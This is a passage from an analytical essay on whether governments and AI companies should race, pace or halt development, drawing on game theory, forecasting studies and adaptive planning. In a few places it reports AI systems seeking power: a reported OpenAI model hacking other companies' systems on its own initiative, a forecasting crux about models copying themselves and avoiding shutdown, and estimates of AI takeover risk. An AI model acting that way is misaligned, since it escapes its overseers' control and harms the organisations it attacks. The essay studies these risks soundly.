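If new evidence then raises the probability of hard alignment to 0.9, his expected scores become 30 for Race, 51 for Pace and 57 for Halt. He now wants to halt as well, so they no longer need a compromise, even though their values haven't changed. If they had bargained without discussing the evidence, they might have settled for Pace when both would have preferred a halt.

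Officials won't always agree on a probability, however much evidence they share. They may also disagree about the decision rule, such as when one uses expected value and another looks only at the worst case. If they still have to act together, bargaining is a reasonable way to decide. But an agreement to pace would then reflect their votes and their fallback, so it wouldn't be evidence that the probability of hard alignment is moderate.

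## How rivals respond to the frame a country or company adopts

Officials who agree to pace AI development decide only what their own country will do. Rival governments will notice the decision, or guess at it, and may change their own plans.

The invented table of scores ignores how rivals respond. It gives racing 100 if a rival's lead is dangerous, whatever the rival does once the race begins. If the rival raced harder in response, the government's lead might be smaller than expected and racing might score only 70. Pacing, with 30 and 80, would then beat racing in both situations, and no probability could justify racing. But the rival might instead use a slowdown to catch up. If that cut pacing's score when alignment is hard from 80 to 60, pacing would never be the best policy, however likely that situation was.

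So a government also has to ask how its own choice will affect its rival's, which is a question for game theory.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Racing is easiest to defend if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view, but first illustrate it with payoffs for two countries that can each race or hold back. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. So both race, although both would be better off if neither did.

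They think these payoffs are wrong and change them in three steps.

| Outcome for a country | Prisoner's dilemma | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first step lowers the payoff when both race, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Developers could lose control of AI, a small group could use obedient AI to seize power, or a country about to lose the race might start a war to avoid losing. Solving alignment would remove only the danger of losing control. With this change alone, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

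The second step lowers the payoff for racing alone, because the winner probably wouldn't gain a decisive strategic advantage. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. Racing is still better if the rival races, so a nervous government might race just in case.

In the third and most important step, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff from 3 to 5 when neither country races, because the two could then agree on safety rules, share safety research and check on each other. The result is a *stag hunt*. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each will go after the stag only if they expect the other to.

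The last step in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument partly assumes that a rival will cooperate, which a sceptic would dispute. A country that holds back gets the benefits of cooperation only if its rival also agrees to the rules and keeps them, and they don't try to estimate how likely that is. They have a good argument that cooperation would serve both countries, but a weaker one that either can count on it.

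### The assurance game

Economists also call a stag hunt an *assurance game*, because each side needs assurance about the other. Here is an invented one in which two countries choose between racing and pacing:

| Your choice | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Call the probability that the rival paces *x*. The expected payoffs are:

- Pace: 3 × *x* + 0 × (1 − *x*) = 3*x*
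- Race: 2 × *x* + 1 × (1 − *x*) = 1 + *x*

Pacing is better when 3*x* is more than 1 + *x*, which happens when *x* is above 0.5. If both countries expect pacing, both pace, and if both expect racing, both race. Each outcome is an *equilibrium*, meaning neither country can gain by changing its choice alone.

A government or company can make a frame true by acting on it. A government that adopts the competition frame tends to avoid slowing its own developers and to obstruct those of its rival. The rival may conclude that it must race too, or that mutual restraint was never possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is a serious risk because they did not believe a race to AGI was under way when they wrote in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many of the best models were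 openly available.

The government's own evidence can mislead it. Suppose the rival paces with probability 0.7 if it expects the government to pace, but only 0.3 if it expects the government to race. A government that has always raced will have seen its rival race most of the time, and might set *x*, the probability that the rival paces, at 0.3 for both choices. Pacing would then seem worth 0.9 and racing 1.3, so the government would keep racing. If it accounted for its influence on the rival, it would value pacing at 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 and choose to pace.

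But influence over a rival is not enough to make pacing the better choice. Even if the rival is certain to race whenever the government races, pacing is better only if the chance *x* that the rival reciprocates is above one third, since 3*x* has to be more than 1.

The government can also try to change the payoffs. If sanctions reduce the payoff for racing alone by 1 point, racing is worth 1 whatever the rival does, and the threshold for pacing falls from one half to one third. The threshold also falls to one third if the government raises the payoff for pacing alone from 0 to 0.5, which it could do by improving its defences or by detecting a rival's cheating early enough to respond.

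Some AI executives describe their position as an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange to introduce *Racing to Ruin*, their study of why companies that would all like to stop may keep going. These statements commit neither man to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

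### When racing stops paying

The assurance game assumes that pacing together is better than racing together. Whether that is true depends on how dangerous racing is. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out how dangerous racing must be for two companies that care only about profit to slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each company in the model chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety work advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable company's AI is ahead of safety work, both companies face a yearly chance λ, called the *hazard*, of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A company's profits grow by a proportion α for each unit of capability it adds and shrink by β for each unit its rival adds. Because α is larger than β, both companies gain when they advance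 together.

Suppose the two companies are level with each other and with safety work, and the hazard is the same however far they go beyond it. If both pace, they advance at speed *g*, so their profits grow at *g*(α − β) a year without any danger. If they discount future profits at a rate *r*, each dollar of current annual profit is worth:

Value of pacing = 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would:

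Value of racing = 1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the number under its fraction is no larger:

*r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* + λ − (α − β)

The discount rate cancels out, which leaves:

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing. For example, if α − β is 0.05, profits grow by 5% a year when both companies race. If safety work moves at 60% of full speed, profits grow by 3% a year when both pace. Mutual pacing then pays at least as well as mutual racing if the hazard is 2% a year or more.

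A second cutoff, at (1 − *g*)α, comes from the case where a company is ahead of a rival that will always race. The leader can remove the danger until its rival catches up by slowing to the speed of safety work, which means giving up 0.4 units of its own capability a year. Because the rival keeps advancing either way, the leader loses the full α on each unit, or 6% a year if α is 0.15.

| Hazard in the example | Possible outcomes |
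|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | The companies can't sustain pacing, so they race |
| Between 2% and 6% | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 6% | Pacing is an equilibrium, but always racing is not |

In the middle range, the companies are in something like the assurance game. Both prefer to pace, but if each expects the other to race, they race. One way to sustain pacing is for each company to pace as long as the other does and threaten to race forever if the other ever speeds up.

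Fudenberg and Koh find the same three ranges when they let the hazard rise as capabilities move further ahead of safety. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient companies all make pacing easier to sustain.

The cutoffs show when pacing is profitable, but racing can be dangerous even below them. A hazard of 1.9% a year adds up to a 17% chance of disaster within ten years, yet the companies in the example would race because they count only their own lost profits. If they also counted some of the harm to others, they would start pacing at a lower hazard.

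Two other results matter for governments that hope companies will slow down. If safety work has already fallen far behind, the leader may prefer to race forever, because its existing systems would stay dangerous throughout a long pause. When one company is behind, it races to catch up while the leader waits, even if both intend to slow down once they are level. The leader could easily mistake the other company's racing for a refusal to cooperate. An American official who sees Chinese developers working at full speed therefore can't tell from that alone whether they would slow down after catching up.

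### Hidden progress and rivals who never stop

AI companies often finish a model long before they release it, and outsiders may know little about it in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a company's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A company that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds. Below the first cutoff, companies can't sustain pacing no matter how short the delay is, but in the middle range they can if the delay is short enough.

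How quickly cheating must be detected depends on how close the companies are to the cutoff. With the same invented figures and a discount rate of 10%, pacing survives a detection delay of up to nearly four years if the hazard is 3% a year, but only about four months if it is 2.1%. When pacing is barely more profitable than racing, even a brief chance to cheat unnoticed undoes it. The suggested remedy is an outside evaluator who works inside each company and reports on its unreleased models, which several American developers had begun to promise in September 2026.

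Transparency doesn't help in every model. *AI arms race*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, describes an older model in which the danger rises when teams know more about each other's progress. One objection in the discussion is that the model has each team choose its safety precautions once and keep them until someone builds AGI. A real company could add precautions later if it became alarmed.

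In *Racing to Ruin*, transparency between two rival companies can help or hurt. Once a company stops development, it can never restart. Advancing the technology creates a danger that ends when both companies have stopped. If each could see immediately when the other stopped, neither would advance the technology beyond a certain point. But if they find out only after a delay, the first to stop falls behind a rival that doesn't know yet, and both may race until a disaster occurs.

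Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that a rival would never stop. The outcome depends on how likely each company thinks this is. With the parameters from their charts and an average delay of two periods before the news arrives, the companies always race if each gives the other less than about a 9% chance of being willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together or race forever. Above 17%, a company does better by stopping first if its rival seems set on racing. At 50%, the chance that two willing companies race forever is at most about 4%.

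These percentages look encouraging mainly because the example assumes a better-than-even chance of disaster in each period of racing. A lower chance of disaster would require more trust.

Faster news of whether a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop first, because the company that does so spends less time exposed. It also makes waiting more attractive, because a company can keep racing until it sees that its rival has stopped. If both companies wait for confirmation, neither stops. For instance, when each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop, speeding up the news at first makes a joint stop impossible, and speeding it up further makes stopping possible again.

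The two models differ mostly because companies can resume development in only one of them. A government that wants to encourage restraint should therefore prefer a reversible slowdown to a permanent stop, since a company risks less by slowing down first if it can resume later.

### The number of competitors

Both of these models have two companies, but the number of companies can also matter. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Giving every company more resources also makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on market size. They find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer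 could each help in some conditions.

This result is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who want more competition to make society resilient. It also doesn't show that a country should merge its AI companies. A single national project would end the race at home, but a foreign government might see it as the start of a much more serious race. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of war from such a project as high, partly for this reason.

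Competition can also make companies wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two companies that can release a possibly unsafe product now or test it first. The first to release gains a larger share of the market. However, both companies may release too early if tests are reliable but being first is valuable enough. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because if one product is safe, the other probably is too, and there will be a valuable market to capture.

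Commercial rivalry doesn't always lead to a race. If tests are unreliable, each company may prefer to let others release their products first and see what goes wrong. Fewer companies then release early than would maximize their combined profits.

Choi and colleagues find that, in some cases, rushing is only one of several equilibria. Each company rushes because it expects the other to, a motive the researchers call fear of missing out. As in the assurance game, a change in expectations could be enough to stop both companies from rushing.

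### An experiment on falling behind

Game theorists usually assume that players work out their best reply, but real people might not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and asked each to run a company in a race to develop a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player's company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5, and Unsafe also earned more points that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company that went furthest won 100 points, and tied companies shared them. A player who won or tied might then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe,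 up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players whose maximum risk was 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those whose maximum was 60%. Players who took more risks in a separate gambling task were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

The prize may explain the first result. In a nine-round game against someone who always played Safe, choosing Unsafe once would win the whole prize instead of half. The risk of a setback would be about 7% in one group and 10% in the other, so the risk differed little between the groups for anyone who rarely chose Unsafe.

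The clearest of the other patterns was that players tended to copy an opponent's Unsafe choice. When a player had just chosen Safe and the two companies were level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect of being behind was small and in the opposite direction.

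The experiment has other limits. The researchers found these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Everyone took part in the same kind of race, so there was no comparison group without a competitor. An unsafe choice endangered only the player's own points, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. Han also received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI.

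The experiment gives some support to the idea that people respond to recklessness by being reckless themselves, even when they are not especially fond of risk. But an online game is not a sound basis for predicting a government's behaviour.

### The case for racing anyway

A government can accept all of this and still have good reasons to race, because its rival may race whatever it does. In the assurance game, racing against such a rival is worth 1 and pacing is worth 0. A rival might be this determined because it thinks AI is easy to control, trusts no foreign promise, or can't restrain its own companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue only that a government can never be certain it faces such a rival. They take no position on what it should do if it were certain.

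In the invented game, a government should race even if it is only 70% sure that its rival will race whatever the government does. The chance that the rival paces is then at most 0.3, so pacing is worth at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, while racing is worth at least 1.

A rival could also promise to pace and break its promise. Training the most advanced models has required large data centres, which are fairly easy to monitor, but better methods may let developers train equally capable models with less equipment. Inspectors might learn a company's secrets while checking that it keeps an agreement, so a government may refuse to let them in. There are also few concrete proposals for punishing a major power that cheats. If a government can't tell a pacing rival from a cheating one, it has little reason to raise its estimate of *x* when the rival promises to pace.

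The most serious argument is about how bad it would be to lose. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that the survival of the free world was at stake. If he is right, pacing while the rival does not should score far less than 0. If it scores −10, and *x* is the probability that the rival paces, then pacing is worth 3*x* − 10(1 − *x*), or 13*x* − 10. That is more than 1 + *x*, the value of not pacing, only when *x* is above about 0.92, so the government should pace only if it is almost sure that its rival will.

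The caution frame leads to the opposite change. If racing together is likely to produce AI that nobody can control, mutual racing is the outcome that should score −10. With the other payoffs unchanged, racing is worth 2*x* − 10(1 − *x*), or 12*x* − 10, which is always less than 3*x*. The government should then pace even if it is certain its rival will race. If losing alone and racing together both score −10, pacing is still at least as good as racing for every value of *x*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this possibility in a footnote but don't include it in their tables.

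People who disagree about whether to race may agree about how a rival will behave. They may differ about how likely a foreign victory and a loss of control are, and which would be worse.

Supporters of racing can also argue that if a rival races anyway, joining in adds little danger. This is true of a country that is level or behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends on the most capable system, so a company that is behind can't reduce it by slowing down on its own, but a leader can. American developers are ahead by most estimates, so the argument is stronger for China than for the United States.

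A lead also gives its holder time to slow down. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and drop to 60% of full speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by 0.4 months every month, so it lasts 15 months. It may last longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. People who favour racing could reply that the leader should build a larger lead now and slow down later, but that works only if the leader does slow down and the rival doesn't speed up in response.

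A country could also try to restrain a determined rival through the mutual threat of sabotage that Schmidt and his co-authors proposed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay the rival but not stop it for good, since better algorithms and chips would eventually make big data centres unnecessary. It would also be dangerous, because a government might have to threaten missile strikes if cyberattacks stopped working, and it could attack the wrong data centre by mistake. They can't say whether this would make nuclear war more likely than a race would.

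Racing therefore makes most sense for a country that isn't ahead, faces a rival it can't influence, and fears defeat more than losing control of AI. The United States fits this description less well than many American supporters of racing suppose. It leads, China's plans show little sign of a rush to AGI, and Chinese developers depend partly on American progress. A government that still considers a foreign victory by far the worst outcome could reasonably race, but it should first find out whether its rival would accept a slowdown that both sides can verify.

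### What the models leave out

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that both companies know the hazard, so it leaves out disagreement about the danger, its most important omission for anyone comparing frames. Suppose that, in the invented example, one company believes the hazard is 5% a year and the other believes it is 1%. The second company's estimate is below the 2% cutoff, so it prefers racing even if it trusts the first completely. Evidence that racing is dangerous might change its mind, but an inspector's proof that both companies keep their promises would not.

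Safety work also advances at a fixed speed in this model, however fast capabilities grow. If safety research depends on having the most capable models, as many supporters of racing think, pacing would help less than it does in the model. Companies in the model also can't move resources from capabilities to safety, although Anthropic has done so in reality.

In the models in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and *Racing to Ruin*, rivals don't copy or steal from each other, so the follower's speed never depends on the leader's. That probably makes a one-sided American slowdown look more damaging than it would be. The models also leave out war, which makes racing look safer than it is.

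Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but a country is harder to treat as a single player than a company is. American developers compete with each other as well as with Chinese ones, and a president may want to slow down while Congress refuses, or the reverse. A foreign government has to guess which frame American leaders hold now and which one their successors will hold.

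## Updating the weights and deciding when to switch

A government may change frames because voters elect someone new, but it should also change frames when the evidence changes. Leaders who have decided to pace need to know how much a piece of news should change the weight they give each frame, and when it should lead them to race or halt instead.

### How evidence shifts credence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, compares how strongly each claim predicted what happened:

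New odds = old odds × (probability of the event if claim A is true / probability if claim B is true)

Suppose the invented government has equal credence in "alignment is hard" and "a rival's lead is dangerous", and assumes that exactly one is true. It is watching for three events. Each has a probability of 0.7 if alignment is hard and 0.4 if a rival's lead is dangerous, so each one that happens multiplies the odds of hard alignment by 0.7 / 0.4, or 1.75. If all three happen and they are independent, the odds become 1.75³, or about 5.36 to 1. The probability that alignment is hard is then about 0.84, which is above the threshold of 0.67, so the government should halt.

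Correlated events are weaker evidence than independent ones. If the three events had a common cause that made the other two certain once one had happened, they would count as a single piece of evidence. The odds would then be only 1.75 to 1 and the credence 0.64, so the government should keep pacing. AI incidents could easily be linked in this way, because companies use similar training methods and a flaw in one company's model may also appear in another's.

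A quiet period is often weak evidence too. If there were a 2% chance of disaster each year when alignment is hard, and no such danger otherwise, a year without a disaster would lower the credence that alignment is hard only from 0.50 to about 0.495. Ten such years would lower it to about 0.45.

A credence doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A government could have a credence of 0.5 because it knows almost nothing or because it has strong evidence on both sides. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends that policymakers assess separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and that it won't. If the evidence is weak on both sides, a government should expect new research to change its credence a lot.

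### Scoring frames by their forecasts

Bayes' rule takes for granted that one of the listed claims is true. If both are wrong, it can still give nearly all the credence to whichever predicts less badly. *Multiplicative weights*, a method from computer science, doesn't need this assumption. It treats each frame as a forecaster and lowers its weight after every mistake:

New weight = old weight × (1 − η × loss)

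The loss measures how wrong a forecast was, from 0 to 1, and η sets how quickly the planner reacts. The planner then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the loss is squared error, and the caution frame gave each of the three events a probability of 0.7, while the competition frame gave each 0.4. When an event happens, the caution frame's loss is 0.3², or 0.09, and the competition frame's is 0.6², or 0.36. If η is 0.5, each event that happens multiplies the caution frame's weight by 0.955 and the competition frame's by 0.82. If all three happen, weights that started equal become 0.61 for caution and 0.39 for competition.

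If a planner forecasts with the weighted average of two frames and chooses η well, then whatever happens, their average loss will exceed the better frame's by at most about 1.7 divided by the square root of the number of forecasts. That margin is about 0.05 after 1,000 forecasts, but about 0.53 after ten, which is too large for the guarantee to be much use.

These weights describe a track record, so the government can't put 0.61 into its table as the probability that alignment is hard. A frame that predicts next year's events well may also be wrong about a catastrophe decades away.

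The weights won't change if the frames' forecasts are equally accurate. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI's long-run dangers, and four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved, and FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Their records so far therefore give little reason to prefer either group's view of the long run.

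### Looking for evidence both sides would accept

FRI then tried to find out what would change people's minds. In April and May 2023, it ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

The researchers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

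The concerned group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small movement had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited new government and public attention to AI risk.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations seem somewhat more flexible. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

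The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. The strongest crux was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

This answer would be expected to reduce the disagreement between the median pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Nearly all of the convergence would come from METR finding nothing, which would make the concerned member less worried. If METR did find these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned member's estimate would rise much more than the sceptic's.

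Other events would change only one group's estimate. A theoretical solution to alignment that most specialists accepted would cut the concerned group's median to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged. Some much-discussed milestones, such as an AI solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, would barely change either group's estimate. For each group, the most informative question due to be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

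Most of the questions don't have to resolve until 2030, but a few may be decided sooner, including whether AI will forecast better than the median of a team of ten superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots, while Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicted that the best humans and AIs would be level in about six months. If AI did beat the team median, the concerned group's median would be 26% and the sceptics' 0.2%, so the result would do little to settle their disagreement.

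Another question is whether a developer will try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. An OpenAI model broke into other companies' systems, which fits part of this description, but the answer depends on what OpenAI then tried to do to the model. A "yes" would put the concerned group's median at 30% and the sceptics' at 0.2%.

The study was small, and participants spent only about ten minutes on most of these forecasts. They also considered one event at a time. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the events are probably correlated and that nobody knows how participants would react to several at once. Several surprises together might close much more of the gap than any single one, or only a little more if they had a common cause.

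The two groups were closer on a longer timescale. The median estimate of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing. Evidence about how fast AI is advancing might matter more to a government than another debate about whether it could ever be dangerous.

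### What better evidence is worth

FRI measured how far an answer would move someone's beliefs. A government also needs to know whether the answer would change its choice. If research raised *p*, the probability that alignment is hard, from 0.45 to 0.60, the government would still pace.

In the two-column example, the best policy at even odds is to pace, with an average score of 55. A decision-maker who knew for certain which column was true would halt if alignment was hard and score 50, or race if a rival's lead was dangerous and score 100. Those scores average 75, so knowing which column is true raises the expected score by 20 points.

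Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time in either situation:

- If it indicates that alignment is hard, *p* rises to 0.8. Halting is then best, with an expected score of 48.
- If it indicates that a rival's lead is dangerous, *p* falls to 0.2. Racing is then best, with an expected score of 80.

The two results are equally likely, so the average is 64 and the test is worth 9 points, less than half as much as a perfect answer. A test that was right 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because it could move *p* only to 0.6 or 0.4, and at either value pacing would still be at least as good as any other choice.

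The government has to compare these values with what it loses by waiting. If it lost 1 point for each month of delay, whatever happened, it should wait up to 20 months for a perfect answer but only up to nine for the 80% test.

Waiting can also make the answer less useful. Suppose the government paces in the meantime and loses part of its lead, so that a late decision to race would score 85 instead of 100. The perfect answer is then worth 12.5 points. The 80% test is worth only 4, because even after a result in favour of racing, racing late has an expected score of 68, which is less than the 70 for continuing to pace. People in the competition frame are therefore right that waiting for research can do harm beyond the money spent on it, but for the same reason they should want the research to start early.

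### Adaptive pathways and signposts

*Adaptive policy pathways*, another method for planning under deep uncertainty, builds later changes into the original plan. Planners list the available actions, estimate the conditions under which each would stop working, and work out which other actions would still be possible at that point. They choose *signposts*, observations named in advance that prompt a review or a change of strategy, and set a trigger value for each. The California water agency's adaptive plan, with its review every five years, was a simple version.

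The invented government could do the same with its three events, assuming they are independent. It would begin by pacing and set a date for counting how many had happened:

| Events that happened | Probability that alignment is hard | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | Halt |
| 2 | 0.60 | Pace |
| 1 | 0.30 | Race |
| 0 | 0.11 | Race |

Officials who disagree about the likely result can still agree on this table beforehand if they accept the same scores and the same probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, which may be difficult.

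A trigger has to allow for the time it takes to act. In the earlier example, a six-month American lead shrinks by 0.4 months every month while only American developers pace. Suppose the government wants them back at full speed before the lead falls below two months. If it needs five months to change the policy and its estimates are three months out of date, it should act when the estimated lead is 5.2 months (2 + 0.4 × 8), which would be only five months after pacing began. If it waited until the estimate was two months, American developers would be more than a month behind before the new policy took effect.

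Planners should also avoid switching back and forth over small changes in *p*. If the invented government lost 3 points with each switch, it should move from pacing to racing only when *p* fell below 0.34, and return to pacing only when *p* rose above 0.46. Between those values, it should keep its current policy.

Maas gives a less formal switching rule in the discussion of *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*. By default, he would spread his effort across research, alignment tools, good precedents, flexible institutions and influence. If advanced AI seemed extremely close and the chances of aligning it seemed reasonably good, he would switch to working on laws for future AI and preparing for a single attempt to align the first AGI. If successful alignment seemed extremely unlikely, he would switch to delaying AGI or preventing anyone from building it.

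He holds this view weakly, and he doesn't say what counts as "extremely". A reader suggested listing the evidence that should change someone's mind about each perspective, including what they might observe over the coming decades, and he agreed to add such a list. The rule also has a timing problem. An international agreement to delay AGI could take years to negotiate, so someone who may need one has to start preparing while the chances of alignment still look fair.

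Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, varies the plan with political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to do:

| Plan | Political will | Time or effort available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years of slow, controlled development |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
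| D | Little support within the company | A small team with limited computing power |

Under Plan E, the fifth plan, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to increase political will. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

The signposts for these plans are political events. A law that slowed American developers and protected their lead might make Plan B possible, and a change of leadership at a company could mean falling back from Plan C to Plan D. Someone could therefore switch plans without learning anything new about how hard alignment is.

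Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. But the estimated risk differs so much between plans that raising political will could be very valuable even if the chance of success is small. A campaign with a 5% chance of moving the world from Plan E to Plan A would reduce the risk by 3.4 percentage points. These are one person's estimates, and different ones could reverse the priorities.

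### Signposts that arrive too late

A signpost is useful only if it appears before the danger. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticizes Google's safety plan on these grounds. The plan tightens precautions as AI becomes more capable. For it to work, capabilities have to improve without large jumps, tests have to reveal dangerous abilities, someone has to know which level of capability is dangerous, and there has to be enough time to work out a response.

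FRI's participants estimated the chance that a jump of this kind would happen by 2030, with the computing power needed to match the best results in a major field of AI falling a hundredfold within a month. The median estimate was 15% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics. A review every six months could miss such a change.

Evidence that would persuade everyone may come too late. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger more than theoretical arguments. Even two AI-caused disasters, with the second killing at least 100,000 people or causing at least $10 billion in damage, would raise their median estimate of existential catastrophe only to 1.3%. A government that waited until sceptics and worried researchers gave similar estimates might wait through both disasters. It would do better to ask what evidence would justify each precaution, since less burdensome precautions need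 much less evidence.

A government can also rely on more than one safeguard. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* favours plans that still work when some of their conditions fail. If three independent conditions each have a 70% chance of holding, a plan that needs all of them has about a 34% chance of working, while a plan that needs any one of them has about a 97% chance. In practice the advantage is smaller, because a sudden jump in capabilities could defeat several safeguards at once.

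### Thresholds that move under pressure

When a signpost appears, people who would lose from the switch have a reason to dispute it. They can say that the test was flawed or the threshold too cautious. AI companies that promise extra safeguards at certain capability levels have the same incentive when those safeguards would delay a product.

Suppose *p* reaches 0.75 in the invented example and officials respond by raising the threshold for halting from 0.67 to 0.80. Under the scores they accepted earlier, halting is worth 47.5 and pacing 42.5, so continuing to pace gives up 5 points. If they have found a mistake in the scores, they should be able to explain why nobody objected earlier.

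FRI's participants disagreed in advance about what some signposts would mean. One sceptic thought that a positive finding from METR might not matter, because the model might barely have the abilities and might not have harmed anyone. Some concerned participants would have found such a result slightly reassuring, as a sign that evaluators were catching problems in time.

Precise wording removes some of this ambiguity, and choosing the judges early also helps. For a question about American AI policy, Rosenberg and colleagues planned to send unclear cases to a panel with equal numbers of people recommended by each side. A government could also make the new policy start automatically unless officials publicly justify an exception. This would make delay harder, but it would also increase the damage from a badly chosen signpost.

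### Choices that cannot be undone

A government can switch policies only if the alternatives are still available. It can tighten a rule later, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or make a rival forget a discovery, and a lost lead may be almost as hard to recover.

In the invented example, suppose a perfect answer will arrive in a year, and the government has to choose a policy for the meantime.

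| Policy while waiting | Best score if alignment is hard | Best score if a rival's lead is dangerous | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Pace | 50 | 85 | 67.5 |
| Halt | 50 | 60 | 55 |

While the government waits, racing does lasting damage if alignment is hard, and halting gives up much of the lead if a rival is dangerous. Pacing lets the government choose either one later with reasonable results. Pacing's advantage depends on how much damage a year of racing does. If the government could stop after that year and still score 40 when alignment was hard, racing while it waited would average 70 and become the better choice.

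People who want to race now and slow down later are in effect making that assumption.

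## How governments, companies and funders combine frames

Governments, companies and funders have tried at least seven ways of acting on both frames, including racing first and slowing down later.

| Way of combining the frames | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and limit | One frame sets the aim and the other rules out some ways of reaching it | American AI policy since 2025 |
| Robust action | The same action helps under either frame | China's effort to make its own chips |
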